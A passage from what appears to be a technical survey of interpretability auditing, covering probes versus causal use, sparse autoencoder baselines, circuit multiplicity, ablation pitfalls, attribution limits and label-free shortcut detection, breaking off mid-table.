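Researchers have studied this problem mostly with probes. If a probe accurately predicts a concept from a network's activations, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe predicted the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from a network with random weights.

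In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in other sentences. With one architecture, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made numerical representations of words that the networks started with. When these were replaced with random starting values, the probe's accuracy fell to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

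To find out whether a network uses what a probe finds, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and watched the output. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
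3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

They also removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations could do damage. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% because the word to predict was visible in the input.

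| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

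Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, though a probe could detect them easily. The most harm came from removing grammatical relations, which were the hardest property to detect. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, though six properties are too few to rule one out. But when BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did, so BERT may use them slightly.

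The large effects in the table are less reliable than the small ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). The original method took out 779 directions to remove grammatical relations, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. But taking out 779 random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the fall doesn't show that BERT needed the grammar. A more precise method took out only 41 directions, and accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random ones. So BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original figure suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

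The same mismatch appears in an image classifier. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy from a token at a single object's position. But when they replaced this token's activations with those from an image with a different count, the transformer's prediction didn't change. In the middle layers, where probes did much worse on these tokens, the same replacement did change the prediction. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers, attention has stopped moving information from the object tokens to the classification token. Their evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of images.

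Studies have found similar gaps in other networks. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines a language model that estimates how expert its conversation partner is. It found that the estimate was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, removing the directions found by probes had about as little effect as removing random ones.

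A probe may also combine features that the network uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a language model's truthfulness probe into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that were only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

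### Shortcuts in the data and in the classifier

A shortcut can be present in the training data without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, developed a way to tell the two situations apart in text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are more common in one class, and a second set of texts has to confirm the association.
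3. A further test looks at texts that contain the pattern but belong to a different class, to see whether the classifier still tends to choose the associated class.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated class falls reliably, the classifier relies on the pattern.

The first step needs no labels, while the second and third need ground-truth labels. The comparison in the last step needs only the classifier's outputs.

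Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns in the training data. A classifier based on BERT relied on nine of them, and one based on RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination made the odds of a contradiction ten times as high. Someone who had studied only the data would probably have listed it as a serious shortcut. The method doesn't examine activations, so it can't show whether the classifiers compute this pattern and ignore it or never compute it.

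On film reviews, they tested 13 patterns, mostly words that express approval or disapproval, and found that the classifier relied on none of them. But the rewriting preserved the sentiment of each review, so other positive or negative words probably remained. A classifier that depends heavily on such words in general could therefore still show no reliance on any of the tested patterns. An edit also can't keep everything else in a text the same, and when several patterns occurred together, the language model removed them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

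### Reading the weights that come next

Someone who prefers not to use outputs has a good reply to all this. The weights that follow a feature can show whether the network uses it. In the three-unit network, h3 has a weight of 0 in the score, so an auditor can rule out coat length without running the network on any animal. In general, when the last hidden layer feeds the class scores directly,

contribution of unit j to the score of class c = w_cj · h_j

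For the cat, this gives 1·1, 1·3 and 0·5, the same as attributing the cat score. But adding these contributions and the constant −2 gives z, so an auditor who has the last layer's activations and the final weights can calculate the output, even if they choose to ignore it.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses final-layer weights to check for shortcuts in a classifier that identifies the fetal body part in an ultrasound image. The method keeps the hidden layers fixed, trains a new final layer to predict the scanner model from the same activations, and calculates the cosine between the scanner weights and the weights for each body part. The activations contained plenty of information about the scanner (AUC 0.91), but the two sets of weights were almost at right angles. As a check, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner,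 and the two sets of weights were more closely aligned.

The method needs a scanner label for each image, but no outputs or ground-truth body-part labels. The cosine can also be low even when the classifier relies on the scanner. For example, if two units both respond to the scanner, and the classifier uses one while the new layer uses the other, the cosine is 0. The method reduces this problem by comparing the weights only along directions in which the activations vary. The cosine would then be 1 if the two units always had the same value, but it could still be misleadingly low if they only usually did.

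Weights can also show that very large activations have less influence than their size suggests. In many transformers, a few of the activations that represent each token are far larger than the rest. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined four language models and found that later layers keep adding to these activations but give them unusually small weights when taking them as input. In one important set of attention weights, the squared weight on a typical large activation was 28% to 43% of the average at the layer where it was smallest. This is evidence against ranking features by size. The large activations may still matter, because a small weight on a huge activation can have an effect, and earlier research connects these activations with how models treat the first token of a text.

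It is harder to tell from the weights how a model uses a feature when many layers lie between the feature and the output. A common shortcut is to multiply a sparse autoencoder feature directly by the model's final weights, skipping the layers in between. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a language model for which this method gives the word "primary". The feature was active on that word, but increasing it moderately didn't make the model write "primary", and increasing it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The shortcut gave the word that activates the feature, but not what the feature does to the output. Running the model once with the feature increased would have revealed this. Across two sizes of the model, Arad and colleagues found that features rarely scored highly both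 for matching the input and for affecting the output.

### When an unused feature starts to matter

A feature that has no effect now may have one after someone fine-tunes the network. If fine-tuning changed the weight of h3 from 0 to 1, the score would be z = h1 + h2 + h3 − 2, and every long-coated animal would score at least 3. The network would classify them all as cats, although its hidden layer had not changed.

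Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of a classifier of toxic comments, and accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst rose from 59% to 72%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that after similar retraining, on average, 65% of the last layer's weights were zero for the Waterbirds photographs and 96% for images of skin lesions. Because this retraining doesn't change the hidden layers, a description of them would be identical before and after, even though the classifier had stopped using many of their features.

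Information that a network doesn't use for its original task can also be useful for a new one. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) studied networks trained without labels, which have a final layer that people usually discard after training. On every dataset tested except ImageNet, the part of the activations that this layer didn't use was more useful for later tasks than the layer's own output. A list of features that a model computes but doesn't yet use could therefore help someone who plans to fine-tune it.

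Unusual inputs can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In every training string, either the brackets were properly nested or the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed. A network could therefore classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

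All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they differed on the new strings. Some followed neither rule and looked only at the first bracket. They can't have used this first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for about half of the incorrect strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for ordinary strings. An auditor who tested the mechanism only on ordinary strings would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

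Li and colleagues also wanted to use a network's behaviour on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. They looked at its attention heads, the parts that determine how much information to take from each position. Some heads treated a position differently if more brackets had closed than opened by that point, which is information needed to check nesting. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

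They then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one kind of nesting-related head, as we would expect if those heads carried out the rule, but strengthened it in networks with another kind. The second kind of head predicted the nesting rule as well as the first, even though it worked against the rule.

This is a good argument for studying activations without first proving that the network uses them. It is less helpful to an auditor with only one classifier, because Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of networks. They also needed the outputs on the new strings to confirm that the heads correlated with the rule. Evidence also suggests that knowing a feature's causal role improves predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted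 whether language models would answer correctly when the inputs changed. Methods based on features with a known causal role outperformed those based on other activations, and the best improved the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods.

### What an explanation without outputs can claim

Activations alone can support the claim that a layer computes a feature on the inputs examined, and that later layers could use it. With the final weights as well, we can calculate how much each unit in the last hidden layer adds to a class score. Claiming that the network's decisions depend on a feature in an earlier layer requires tracing or testing that feature's effect.

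The most useful test to add is removing the feature, running the rest of the network and counting how many predicted classes change. The auditor should compare this count with the count from removing random features of similar size. The test needs no ground-truth labels. In the three-unit network, setting h2 to zero changes four of the eight decisions, and setting h3 to zero changes none. Recording the scores is also useful, because setting h1 to zero changes some scores but no decisions.

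Removing a feature can give misleading results, depending on the inputs tested. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention in their networks, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the new strings were often large. An auditor who finds no change on ordinary photographs should therefore repeat the test on unusual ones, such as dogs with red patches, before concluding that the network doesn't use the feature.

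## Testing an explanation when no correct one is available

Anyone can check an explanation of the three-unit network against its formulas. For a large network, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so researchers use indirect tests. They measure how well an explanation reproduces activations or predicts what the network does. They remove parts of the network, repeat the analysis on random weights or with a new random seed, and try their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. None of these tests requires ground-truth labels, but an explanation can pass any one of them and still be wrong.

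### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is easy to measure and needs only activations. Researchers usually report it as

explained variance = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activations. A low value means that the explanation leaves a lot out, but a high value doesn't mean that the features are right. In the earlier example, a cat's face gave two neurons the activations (1, 1) and the front of a car gave them (1, 0). A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs both pictures perfectly. So does a dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which no entry stands for a cat's face. The penalty on active features favours the first dictionary, because it needs only one feature per picture.

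In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this penalty is enough. They created artificial activations by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200, then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction.

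When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is worrying for an auditor because a shortcut, such as one hospital's marker, may appear in very few images.

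A failure on planted features is more informative than a success, because the planted features were independent of each other, which should make them easier to find than real ones. TopK's success may not carry over to real networks, where Korznikov and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage.

### Predicting what the network does

An explanation should also predict the model's outputs on inputs not used to construct it. Testing this requires those outputs but no true labels. For the three-unit network, the rule "cat if there is a patch" predicts all eight decisions, while "cat if it is cat-shaped" predicts four. But in a sample where 90% of cats and 10% of dogs have a patch, the shape rule, though wrong, predicts 90% of the decisions. The test therefore has to include inputs on which the competing explanations disagree.

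Researchers usually test explanations of autoencoder features by predicting activations instead of outputs. They have a language model guess from a feature's description which examples activate it, and score the guesses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for autoencoders trained on real language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

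Trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, especially with the larger models. The test was not trivially easy, because scores were close to chance when a word was represented by fresh random numbers each time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate. Random weights still pass on information about the input, and a feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe in any network. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers. An image classifier with random weights could similarly have a unit that responds to red, so an accurate description of a unit as "red" is not evidence that the classifier learned to detect red patches during training.

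### Random baselines for autoencoders

Another control keeps the real network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues set either the dictionary entries or the patterns that activate them to random values, froze them, and trained only the rest. In a milder version, the dictionary entries could change as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at or above 0.8. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

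| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Chance is 0.5 in the concept column. The last column measures how well someone can use the features to change one of the model's answers without changing a related one, such as the country Paris is in but not the language Parisians speak. Descriptions of features also scored almost as well with the near-random dictionary (0.88) as with the fully trained one (0.90).

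Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This seems right, but the results are less damaging to autoencoders than they first appear, because no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Across three layers in two models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 of them and on editing in 20.

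The near-random dictionary can also learn quite a lot. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction, so the dictionary's good scores are not due purely to chance. The two stricter baselines are a better guide to what random features can achieve.

A related control compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no connection to the task. Enkhbayar (2025) used this control in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to select 129 of 512 features as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews, but the method needs the sentiment labels.

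### Repeating the analysis

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so an auditor can retrain it from a different start and see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature from one run with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pattern that activates it and its dictionary entry each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

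Two runs on the language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. With a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses features that an auditor would want to know about.

The overlap depends heavily on the settings. Longer training increased it, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Older designs that penalise the total size of the features' activations were more stable than TopK, the design that did best on planted features. An auditor who chose a design only for its stability might therefore recover fewer of the true features.

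Agreement between runs shows that a result doesn't depend on the random start, but the result may still be wrong or unimportant. For example, k-means would group the animals in the three-unit network by coat length every time, even though coat length is irrelevant.

### One network, many explanations

Two runs may also disagree because the network has more than one correct explanation. Suppose we add a second patch detector to the three-unit network, h4 = max(0, 3c), and give it the same weight as the first:

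z = h1 + h2 + 0·h3 + h4 − 2

The patch still determines every decision. A circuit containing only h2 reproduces all the decisions, as does one containing only h4, so the decisions give no reason to prefer either circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its outputs perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations, or consistent ways to describe its units as logic gates such as AND and OR.

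They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could implement it. They swapped activations between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, with 159 different assignments of units in total.

Some of this multiplicity is trivial. In the original three-unit network, any circuit that includes h2 reproduces the decisions, whatever else it contains. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Large networks trained on many tasks may therefore be less ambiguous than their size suggests, but nobody can count the alternatives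 in such networks to check.

Evidence from real language models is mixed on whether different circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If this is typical, it matters little which circuit is used. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

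The level of detail also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components used mostly the same parts for every example of a task, but they also used mostly the same parts for other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

An auditor may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what the network does and shows how to change it. In the network with two patch detectors, an auditor who finds either circuit learns that decisions depend on the patch. Only someone who wants to repair the network by removing the detectors needs to know that there are two.

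### Claims that experiments can settle

Limited claims are easier to establish than the claim "this is the mechanism". In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined claims such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer". To test one, they replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from another input and counted how often the output changed to match the other input.

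They prove that, to establish such a claim reliably, an experimenter needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. Here α is the acceptable probability of error, and D* is the information that each trial provides, on average, to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

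D* can be zero for someone who sees only outputs. He and colleagues built two networks with different internal connections but identical output probabilities for every input. No number of queries could distinguish them, but recording one internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This is a good argument for white-box access when the question is about mechanism.

In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, 220 of 223 claims about circuits were certified. This is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, because showing that one set of heads carries the answer doesn't rule out that another set does too.

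They also trained 30 small networks on the same task, all of which reached 100% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of a model still holds after the supplier retrains it, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged.

### What ablation can get wrong

An auditor who ablates one unit at a time can miss a feature that the network uses. In the network with two patch detectors, setting h2 to zero changes no decisions, because h4 still raises the score enough. Setting h4 to zero also changes none, but setting both to zero changes four of the eight decisions, so the patch does matter.

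The replacement value matters too. In the original network, setting h2 to zero makes every animal a "dog". Setting it to its average of 1.5 gives

z = h1 + 1.5 − 2 = h1 − 0.5

The network now classifies animals by shape, which it never did before. Each replacement changes four of the eight decisions, but for different animals. A third option, resampling, replaces the activation with one from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

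These examples break assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions and lists three for replacing activations: the chosen components account for every route through which the effect can occur, the replacement does not activate a normally inactive route, and the measure of the network's behaviour reflects the causal property under study.

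Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied what this does to the choice of a circuit. To score a circuit S, researchers usually replace the signals outside it and compare its output probabilities with those of the whole model M:

F(S) = −E[ KL(p_M ‖ p_S) ]

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical, so a higher F is better. Geng and colleagues compared this score with how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer on new inputs, always using resampling. For most tasks, the right answer was the one the whole model gave, even when the model was wrong. A pair of circuits of equal size was "misranked" if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

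They used four automated methods to find circuits for four tasks in small language models. The ranges cover the four methods.

| Replacement used in the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another input | 13.2–24.4% | 0.9–2.0 points |
| Average activations | 18.8–46.2% | 1.3–4.3 points |
| Zeros | 37.6–44.1% | 1.4–11.8 points |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so the scores carry information. The losses in the first row are also small. Each circuit had 100 test inputs, so a loss of one or two points is one or two inputs, and chance may account for some of the misrankings. The two measures can also legitimately differ, because a small change in probability sometimes changes the answer and a large one sometimes doesn't. The results for zeros are harder to explain this way. When the researchers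 swapped randomly chosen components in and out of a known circuit for a task that compares years, scoring with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to "context distortion", in which the units in the circuit receive unusual inputs and behave differently, much as the cat score starts to follow shape when h2 is fixed at its average value. They selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings. In 60 cases, restoring the signals to about 5% of the eligible parts of the network was enough. This is good evidence for their explanation, but restoring signals can't replace the score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it can't compute itself.

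The study's second measure also depends on outputs and resampling. A circuit could give the same answers as the model by a different mechanism. The study therefore shows that choosing a circuit by its score can lead to a worse imitation of the model, but it doesn't show how often the chosen circuit uses the wrong mechanism.

### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

A circuit can also change when someone adds or removes a few of the images used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem with a voting procedure:

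1. Take 1,000 random samples of the images, leaving out each image with 60% probability.
2. Run the same circuit-finding method on every sample.
3. Keep a component if more than 95% of the resulting circuits include it, and leave it out otherwise.

For components that are consistently included or consistently excluded, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same after any r changes to the set of images, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one image. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, and

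r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where τ is the voting threshold and p is the probability of leaving out an image. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is about 1.17, which rounds down to one image. Larger sets of images allow stronger guarantees.

On ImageNet, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with about a third of the network's components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of them. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the certified circuits reached 94% and the ordinary ones 60%.

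This accuracy does not show that the circuit is faithful to the network. The whole network classified only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so a circuit that classifies 94% correctly does not reproduce the network's behaviour. Anani and colleagues also tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The accuracy test also needs class labels. It replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros, which was the worst-performing replacement in the study by Geng and colleagues. Certification solves the stability problem, but an auditor still needs to test whether the stable circuit describes the network.

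### Tests of attribution

The comparison with random weights was first used to test saliency maps, which display an attribution as a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and looked at how the maps changed. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, often tracing the edges of the object, so those maps couldn't explain what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test because their maps did change.

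Passing the test shows only that an attribution depends on the weights. In the three-unit network, comparing a cat with a patch to a dog with a patch gives the patch a score of 0. The score for shape would change with different weights, so this attribution would pass even though it misses the patch, which determines every decision.

Attribution methods also disagree, as they did about body mass index in the diabetes example from Rawal and colleagues. Using the same target and baseline for each method can remove some of the disagreement. Even then, the methods may measure different things, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do for min(x₁, x₂). Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness, such as assigning no importance to a missing patch when the baseline lacks it too.

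There are also limits that no better algorithm can remove. Consider two models with a single input:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x for x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x

The models f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete attribution method must therefore give the input a score of 1 in both models when x = 1. But a slight increase in x raises f and lowers g, so the score can't be used to predict the effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for sufficiently flexible models, complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves.

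The practical approach is to state the question first and then query the model directly. Running f and g at 1 and 1.01 answers the question above. In the diabetes example, an auditor who wants to know whether a lower body mass index would change the prediction can enter a lower value and compare the predictions. This answers only the question asked, but it doesn't depend on how an attribution method divides credit.

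Whoever supplies the model can manipulate both kinds of explanation, for example by training the network so that its activations or attributions look harmless but its decisions stay the same.

### A minimum set of checks

None of these checks needs ground-truth labels. If an explanation uses a name such as "red patch", a person or another model still has to judge which images fit the name.

| Check | Outputs needed? |
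|---|---|
| Compare predicted activations with real ones on new inputs, including unusual combinations of features | no |
| Repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | only for attributions |
| Compare a sparse autoencoder with one whose dictionary is fixed at random | no |
| Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and other samples of inputs, and report which findings return | only for attributions |
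| Try the method on artificial activations or a hand-built network with a known mechanism | only for attributions |
| Remove the feature, along with any duplicates, using at least two replacement values, and compare the changed predictions with those from removing random features | yes |
| Write down what the explanation predicts for altered inputs, then run the model on them | yes |

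## What an audit cannot learn without labels

An explanation can pass every faithfulness check even when the classifier's decisions are wrong, because those checks only compare the explanation with the network. Checking the decisions requires information from outside the network, so more access to the weights doesn't help.

### One network in two worlds

Suppose an animal shelter uses the three-unit network, in which a red patch determines every decision. In one case, the classifier's job is to name the ward, and the patch is an official tag that staff put on every animal that belongs in the cat ward, including the occasional nervous dog. In the other, its job is to name the species, and the patch is a mark accidentally left by the camera used for most of the cat pictures.

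| Animal | Prediction | Correct class if the patch is a tag | Correct class if the patch is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with patch | cat | cat | cat |
| Dog with patch | cat | cat | dog |
| Cat without patch | dog | dog | cat |
| Dog without patch | dog | dog | dog |

If these four kinds of animal are equally common, the network is 100% accurate in the first world and 50% accurate in the second. Its weights, activations, scores and attributions are the same in both. "The patch determines the decision" is therefore a faithful explanation in both worlds, even though the classifier works as intended in the first and relies on a shortcut in the second.

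### What could supply the verdict

Ground-truth labels can distinguish the two worlds only if the sample includes images that break the link between patches and cats. If every cat in the sample has a patch and no dog does, the network is 100% accurate in both worlds, however many labels the auditor collects. One reliably labeled dog with a patch would be enough to tell the worlds apart.

Group labels alone can't do this. An auditor who knows which animals have patches can calculate that the network calls 100% of patched animals and 0% of the others "cat". These rates measure how much the network relies on the patch, but they are the same in both worlds. If the auditor also has ground-truth labels, they can calculate accuracy for each combination of class and patch. The lowest of these, the worst-group accuracy, is 0% in the second world. Some researchers use "group label" for the combination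 itself. In *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of shortcut research, a group label is the class paired with the suspect attribute, so group labels in that sense already include the true classes.

An expert who knows that the patch is an official tag could settle the question without labelling any images. Expert judgement may be necessary even when labels are available, because people disagree about what makes a feature unacceptable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Instead, researchers objected to a feature for one or more of four reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it wouldn't work on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it could cause harm.

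One of Bell and Wang's examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on a hospital-specific metal token in the corner of the X-ray. All four objections apply to this detector, but they don't always apply together. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night sky could predict the tides reasonably well, because both depend on the moon. Someone who objects only to features that fail on new data might accept a model based on this, while someone who insists on causes would reject it.

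*Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for studying shortcuts, notes that people use context too and proposes a narrower standard. It counts a feature as harmful if it can trigger a class by itself when the object isn't in the picture. The patch does this on a picture of a dog. But in the first world the patch should do this, so applying the standard still requires knowing what the class means.

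### Finding a shortcut from the model's mistakes

Suppose that the patches are an accident but nobody suspects them, so there are no group labels. Vitry and colleagues look for the shortcut in the classifier's mistakes. A cat that the network fails to recognise still looks like a cat, so the thing it lacks is probably the shortcut. A dog that the network mistakes for a cat doesn't look like a cat, so the shortcut probably caused the error. The method has four steps:

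1. Take the images that the network assigns to a class, cut them into small crops and record the crops' activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Decompose the activations into a few concepts, A ≈ UWᵀ. Each row of A holds the activations for one crop, each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present. No number may be negative, so concepts can add up but can't cancel out.
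3. For each misclassified image, move the activations in the direction that reduces the loss, a′ = a − d · ∂L(h(a), y)/∂a, where d is the step size. Set any negative results to zero and leave the weights unchanged.
4. Record which concepts this step switches on or off.

The bias score of a concept is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

For class members that the classifier missed, E_FN is the share on which the step switches the concept on, minus the share on which it switches the concept off. For images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the class, E_FP is the share switched off minus the share switched on.

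We can try this on the three-unit network, treating each hidden unit as a concept. The long-coated cat without a patch has activations (1, 0, 5), and the network classifies it as a dog. A step towards "cat" raises h1 (shape) and h2 (patch). Shape is already active, so only patch switches on. The long-coated dog with a patch has activations (0, 3, 5), and the network classifies it as a cat. A large enough step towards "dog" switches patch off, and shape is already at zero. Coat never changes, because its weight in the score is 0. Patch therefore gets a bias score of 1, and shape and coat get 0.

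If the patch is an official tag, the network makes no mistakes, so the method has nothing to score. An auditor who uses predicted classes in place of true ones also finds no mistakes, because each prediction is compared with itself. The method therefore needs ground-truth labels.

Vitry and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers trained on data in which a shortcut matched the class 95% of the time. They removed every concept with a bias score above 0.55 from the activations, without retraining, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

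| Task | Shortcut | Unchanged | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
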